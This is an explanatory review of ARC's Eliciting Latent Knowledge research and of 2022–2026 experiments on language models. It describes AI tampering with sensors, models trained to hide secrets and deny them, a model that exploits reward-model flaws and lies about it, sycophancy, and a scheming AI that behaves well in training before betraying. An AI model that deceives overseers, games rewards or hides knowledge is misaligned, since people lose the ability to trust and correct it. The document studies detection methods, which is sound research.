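Explanations do little to help the vault's owner if no efficient program can tell which one applies. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this problem with the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test picks a random number a smaller than n and passes n if dividing aⁿ by n leaves the remainder a. All primes pass, but so do the rare Carmichael numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, for a different reason. Subtracting 1 from each of 561's prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. Someone using the test to search for a prime with some unusual extra property might get a Carmichael number instead, just as a search for plans that produce reassuring video might turn up tampering.

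Better primality tests than the Fermat test exist, and ARC knew of no two clearly different mechanisms that are impossible to tell apart efficiently. But the Fermat test doesn't automatically lead to a better one, and mathematicians had it for many years before they found a reliable replacement in the 1970s. Training might likewise produce a predictor that forecasts the results of both honest plans and tampering, without any feasible way to learn the program that separates them. The post puts the chance at perhaps 20% that some formal version of "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and enough to rule out tampering.

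If no such program exists, the earlier strategies fail too, because even with perfect labels and a perfect penalty, training can't find an honest reporter that doesn't exist. It would also be unclear whether the predictor "knows" about the tampering. One fallback would be the better sensors that ARC had hoped not to depend on.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

By 2025 ARC had reorganised its research around a more concrete goal, which *ARC progress update* (Neyman, 2025) describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding what a network outputs. Rare failures motivate this goal. Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸, so sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to find one. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate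 the probability of each with a few million runs and multiply the results. Failures this rare matter because circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for every network architecture, some estimator can predict a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The estimator is given the network's weights and an explanation no longer than those weights. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, ARC requires the same explanation to work for randomly chosen questions about the network.

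The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. Mike Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the working rule that an estimator should never assume unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Winer's example scores each whole number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and asks for the average score up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator counts the unchecked numbers as zero, because there is no known reason for them to lean either way, and returns 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the scores did lean one way, ARC would expect there to be a reason, which someone could supply as an argument. Under the same rule, an AI's good behaviour on every test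 is not enough for an estimator to predict that it will behave well elsewhere.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Their method starts from the known bell-shaped distribution of the inputs and works out approximately how the activations are distributed, layer by layer, without running any input through the network. It tracks the activations' averages, how pairs of them vary together, and higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from the bell shape.

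In a network with n units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². The new method takes time proportional to n/ε², if the number of layers is fixed and ε² is no larger than about 1/n². In experiments with 256 units per layer, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. The gains were greatest for rare events. Using roughly as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%, where sampling does worse than always guessing zero.

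These figures count arithmetic operations, and the unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling does. More importantly, the networks are untrained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would update the explanation after each step of training to account for specific correlations that the present method ignores. In ARC's experiments on small language models, a method inspired by heuristic explanations beat plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs but did not beat a direct search for inputs that cause them, according to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*.

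ARC wants to watch training because a network's structure may be too hard to find in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one could efficiently learn anything from its code beyond its output for each input. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm equally well, inspecting them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. Winer therefore proposes recording each piece of structure as it forms. ARC might then have to ask a company that builds on an old base model to train a new one from scratch, which could be expensive.

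### What this has to do with ELK now

In Winer's account, ARC hopes to turn the record of training into advice for an estimator, use the estimator to compute how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model to lower that figure. Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now. Winer writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and admits to having no idea how it would work, though many colleagues are still optimistic. Winer's post was still the newest on ARC's website in mid-November 2026.

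A better estimate of how often a detector will sound the alarm does not make the detector harder to fool. If the detector relies on camera images of the vault, even an exact estimate would count every theft the cameras miss as safe. Neyman acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it, but mostly sets that problem aside. So the part of the agenda that has produced theorems addresses rare failures that a detector would recognise, while solving ELK still depends on anomaly detection or some substitute for it.

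### A former researcher's objections

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has pointed readers to a critical series of posts by David Matolcsi, who worked there from October 2023 to January 2025. Matolcsi worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the model. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and the rest of the explanation is American history. ARC has to take such facts as given, but then it needs a reason not to take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given too. The search for explanations could also run out of resources before it reached any deception, for example by trying to link falling apples to the Moon's orbit through a theory of gravity that the model never learned.

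Matolcsi also doubts that anomaly detection can distinguish harmful behavior from behavior that is only unfamiliar. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots and the AI saves the diamond with a swarm of its own. No trusted episode contains anything like this, so a check strict enough to catch tampering may flag the rescue too. A looser check might miss a scheming AI, because the same motive, gaining power, underlies both its good behavior in training and its later betrayal. Matolcsi puts the full plan's chance of success close to zero and recalls that colleagues usually said 10–20%.

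In a 2026 reply, someone newly back at ARC, apparently Christiano, wrote that ARC now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. For example, an estimator should predict more accurately than playing out games would how much losing a queen hurts a chess program's chances. ARC would accept facts without explanation only when they concern data from the outside world, and it would prefer simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The search for an explanation would no longer involve deciding what is worth explaining, because one explanation about as large as the network should answer typical questions about it.

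This gives a clearer answer about where to draw the line but makes the task much harder, and the reply concedes that the agenda now looks more ambitious. Nobody has yet explained a trained chess network in this way. The objections to anomaly detection are harder to settle, because ARC can't yet say what the check would compute.

### Christiano's return

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced his return as executive director and reduced the agenda to two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds to the second bet, that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. His grounds for optimism are that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand, so gradient descent might be able to explain the far more complex behaviours it finds.

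Christiano sees ARC's work as a backup in case current alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he considers 20–30% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before such AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do this for models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions about the models' behaviour that sampling cannot. He still believes explanations would let developers define a training objective by what causes a sensor reading, which is the earlier route to ELK. ARC has spent little time on that recently because he expects finding explanations at all to be the bottleneck. He thinks the approach is now specific enough that, if it fails, ARC has a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

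## Experiments on language models, 2022 to 2026

While ARC worked on theory, other researchers tested ELK methods on language models. Scoring a method requires someone to know the right answers, whereas ELK is hard when nobody does. Researchers therefore withhold the answers from the method and use them only for scoring. How much a result bears on ELK depends on whether the model really knew the fact, how the researchers knew it, and whether the withheld answers resemble ones that people could never supply.

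### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train a probe with no answers at all. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no", and records the model's activations on both. The probe gives the statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises this loss, averaged over the questions:

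(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to 0.

The test questions came from ten standard datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review is favourable. Averaged over five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also showed the models a run of wrong answers before each question. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the activations still carried the right answers when the model's output was wrong.

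Features other than truth can also have this consistency. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-no feature of the questions can achieve the minimum loss. Suppose half the prompts end in "banana" and the other half in "shed". A probe that outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every banana prompt, and the reverse for every shed prompt, has zero loss, but its output carries no information about the film. When Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment, many of the trained probes behaved this way. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice into each prompt, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Even when the prompt described her attitude only in general terms, almost half the CCS probes learned her view on the questions that attitude affected.

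Alice corresponds to the rater in ARC's problem. Her opinions and the beliefs of a person watching the vault's camera are both as consistent under negation as the truth is. The CCS loss therefore can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, and which one CCS finds depends on what is prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same difficulty for any later method that uses consistency to search for knowledge.

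### From easy questions to hard ones

ARC's first idea was to train a reporter on easy cases and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic error if it contains "Bob". In the addition set, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 31 + 45 = 76 and accepts 31 + 45 = 86. The researchers know the truth by arithmetic, and the model has learned it from the Alice examples.

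Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the Alice questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of the Bob questions. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A probe trained to reproduce the Bob answers scored 0.53, close to guessing, and a probe trained on correct answers to Alice questions scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on easy Alice questions scored 0.79, which closes about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. So the quirky models still represent the right answer when they output the wrong one, and a probe trained on easy examples can often find it.

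This result is the most encouraging of the early experiments, but it depends on which layer the probe reads. Probes in the middle layers tended to match the truth, while some in later layers matched whatever the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues chose the layer by a rule that uses only the easy questions, so they didn't need the hidden answers. In ELK, though, the probe must distinguish the truth from what a person would believe, and a predictor might represent both in the same layers.

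They also tried a simple form of anomaly detection. A detector learned the usual pattern of probe outputs on easy Alice questions and flagged departures from it. It distinguished hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector is a statistical test for unusual activations and doesn't use an explanation of the model's behaviour, so the result doesn't settle whether ARC's version would work.

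*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) recreated the SmartVault more closely, in Python. Each example is a short program that puts a diamond object in a list representing the vault, then runs lines of code for a protector and a robber. Three sensors report the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a text description of the contents. In one program, the code first overwrites the functions that report shine and contents. The robber then removes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness remains, so all three sensors still indicate that the diamond is there.

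A small model learned to predict the readings from the code. Roger and colleagues gave their methods 5,000 trusted programs, in which the readings always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% were successful fakes. The methods had to distinguish the fakes from real successes using only the code and the readings. The researchers could check the answers by running each program and looking in the list. Four techniques did better than the simple baselines. One of them learns from failed tampering. If the sensors disagree, something has probably interfered with them, so a probe trained to recognise disagreement may also recognise interference that fakes all three readings. A more capable AI would make fewer failed attempts, which would leave the probe less to train on.

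Roger and colleagues describe the techniques' performance on the diamond programs as close to that of a probe trained on the true answers in one passage and far from it in another, so it is hard to say how much room for improvement remained. The techniques did worse on the other datasets. One consists of stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors, and some probes trained on trusted examples ranked its faked successes above the real ones. On the dataset closest to ordinary practice, which involves judging whether code that passes its tests is correct, no technique improved much on the baselines.

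### Models with something to hide

The quirky models make mistakes on cue but don't conceal anything. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact and deny knowing it. There are three kinds:

- A "Taboo" model, which the group had introduced in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), gives hints about a secret word without ever stating it.
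- A second model obeys an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, and never reveals the instruction.
- A third model gives advice suited to a user of one gender and denies knowing the user's gender.

The researchers know the secrets because they taught them to the models through fine-tuning. They also checked that the models had learned them. On tasks that require the secret, the fine-tuned models did about as well as the original model did when told the secret.

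In the test, a smaller language model acts as auditor and guesses the secret with help from one technique at a time. The most effective techniques needed no access to the audited model's internals. They had that model continue a text that would naturally go on to reveal the secret, sometimes outside its usual role as the assistant. Techniques that read the activations also helped, but less. These results are useful to auditors, but we can learn rather little about ELK from them. Prompting a model to reveal a fact works when the model could state it and fails to do so only because it was trained to hide it. A human simulator has no trained secrecy to overcome. It fails to report the truth because nothing in its training favored the truth over human belief where the two differ.

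*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) replaced the planted secrets with real ones by studying Qwen3 models, which have correct knowledge about sensitive topics but conceal it because of their training. Starting the model's reply for it, showing it examples of the desired behaviour, and fine-tuning it for honesty worked best for eliciting truthful answers. For detecting lies, probes did about as well as a language model asked to classify the answers, and used less compute. This set-up is more natural than planting secrets, but people still know the censored facts from other sources.

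### Reporters that read activations

The nearest thing to ARC's reporter is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles from copies of the target model. The target reads a text, and the researchers copy its activations v from one layer. They then give the oracle a question with placeholder tokens in it and change the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder to

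h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The rescaling gives the copied activation the same length as the oracle's own, and the oracle then answers in words. It learned to do so from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions the target was following, yes-no questions with known answers, and exercises in predicting the words before or after the copied activations.

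Karvonen and colleagues applied these oracles to the secret-keeping models without further training. The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On the encoded instructions it scored 59% against 52%. In another test, they fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle only the activations from a sentence containing a person's name. It answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models answered more than 80% correctly when asked directly, so the oracle missed most of what they could report. Part of this gap may come from the open models themselves. They did little better than chance on yes-no questions, which suggests that their knowledge of the facts was brittle.

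Using invented people guards against text inversion, in which an oracle can reconstruct the text that the target was reading and answer as any other reader of that text would. This is close to a human simulator, with text in place of the video. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion as a major frustration in evaluating oracles, and also lists false and vague answers as faults. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the oracle often guesses when it has little information.

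Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, had some success with that problem. On the secret-word task, having the oracle score each candidate answer was more accurate than the other methods, and the resulting confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. The auditor must be able to list the candidates, which is easy for a narrow ELK question such as whether the diamond is in the room. It is harder to interpret an oracle's failure to mention a concept, because the concept may be present in the activations even when a fine-tuned oracle doesn't mention it, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026).

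Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, don't need questions with known answers. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that one model describes an activation in words, a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and both are trained to make the reconstruction error small. This is a working method similar to the contest entries that rewarded a reporter for being useful to another AI. ARC thought such a reporter could be informative without being truthful. The descriptions make checkably false claims about the text, at a rate that doesn't fall during training. This shows that better reconstruction need not make the descriptions more truthful, though it doesn't prove that the models use a hidden code.

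The usual first stage of training also favours descriptions of the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that both models first train on Claude's summaries of the text that came before each activation. Even so, the descriptions can contain more than the target model would report. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well Qwen3-8B could report attributes such as a writer's native language, which it tested with English essays by people with nine different native languages. Qwen3-8B was given either a document or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on that document. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of wording the question.

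This experiment is closer to ELK than one that uses a planted secret. Nobody trained the model to know or hide a writer's native language, and the correct answer comes from a record of the writer rather than from someone's judgment of the essay. But "native language" is still a human concept, and someone could write down the answer.

### Training a model to be honest

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) had the model report on itself. They trained an "honest persona" into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model answers. They then switched the adapter on, and the persona reviewed the answer and marked it as a pass or a fail. Training the persona can't change the model's ordinary behaviour, because the adapter is off during normal use.

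To make training data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one meant to provoke bad behaviour. It received the model's answers under both sets, then wrote the review that an honest persona should give. It therefore had information that someone reading only the answer would lack, much like the trusted operator in ARC's game.

The test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that exploits invented flaws in a reward model, such as a tendency to give higher scores to answers that mention countries' populations. The Llama model was also trained to deny doing this.

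| Reviewer | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The biased model without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama, which doesn't know the invented flaws | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Persona trained on ordinary Llama's answers | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Persona trained on the biased model's answers, with related topics left out | 96.3% | 95.6% |

The gap between the second row and the last two is good evidence that the persona uses knowledge specific to the biased model. In some reviews, the persona named the invented flaw. The fourth row matters most, because that persona had no training on reward exploitation or sycophancy and still reported the behaviour. But Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once, and they report results from the best of two to four ways of asking for the review.

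In these versions, the adapter is also on while the model rereads its answer, so the persona doesn't work from quite the same activations that produced it. When Dietz and colleagues kept the original activations, overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to 84.8% for the first persona and 87.3% for the second. Some of the success may therefore come from the model re-evaluating its answer after learning about the flaws. This may not matter for auditing, but in ELK re-evaluation helps only if the output contains enough information to reveal the truth.

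*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) attaches a description of the judge to every training example, because models learn to give answers their judge will approve of. When the model is used, the description is of an ideal judge instead. In ARC's terms, the model is still a human simulator, but the human it simulates is replaced by the ideal judge. If the model has learned to fit its answers to the judge described, its answer for a judge who can't be fooled should be the true one.

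In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. It received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for accepting one, where s measures how suggestible the judge is. Training used values of s from 0.5 to 1.5, and the test described a judge with s = 0. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions of the judge. In six of nine training runs, the model learned to follow the description, while in the other three it stayed sycophantic.

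In a second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked to write without bias. Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training on the same articles without labels and 82.0% for the original model. The labels therefore prevented only part of the drop.

The arithmetic test requires less generalisation than it seems to. The true answer earns the most whenever s is below 1, so training rewarded honest answers across half the range of s. In ELK, every judge who gives feedback misses the undetectable thefts, so the model would have to work out what a better judge would want. It might assume that a better judge is a person who reasons perfectly with human concepts. In ARC's game, a reporter modelled on such a person missed the transistor attack.

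### Whether models' concepts match ours

In nearly all these tests, the hidden fact is one that people can state and check, such as a sum, a secret word, or a diamond in a list, so there is no ontology mismatch. The experiments show that the truth is often easy to extract when the model and the researchers share a concept. This supports the hope that ELK will be easy in practice, but the evidence comes from cases where ARC would also expect the direct translator to be simple.

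In autumn 2026, researchers re-examined the long-held belief that a typical neuron, a single unit in a network, mixes unrelated concepts. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published that October, argued that this belief was largely a misreading and that people can now understand most neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) states the claim as follows: about 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

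This weakens one of ARC's reasons for expecting a messy mismatch, which was that researchers in 2021 could make sense of only some of what they found inside language models. It is weaker evidence against a mismatch in the predictor ARC had in mind, because language models learn from text that people wrote. Human concepts are useful to them from the start, whereas a model trained on sensor data might have less use for those concepts. The number of parts also grows with model size. In the Gemma 3 family, inneratom-ai found that the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Readable parts also don't guarantee a short translation, since every variable in ARC's Game of Life example has a clear meaning and the translator is still long.
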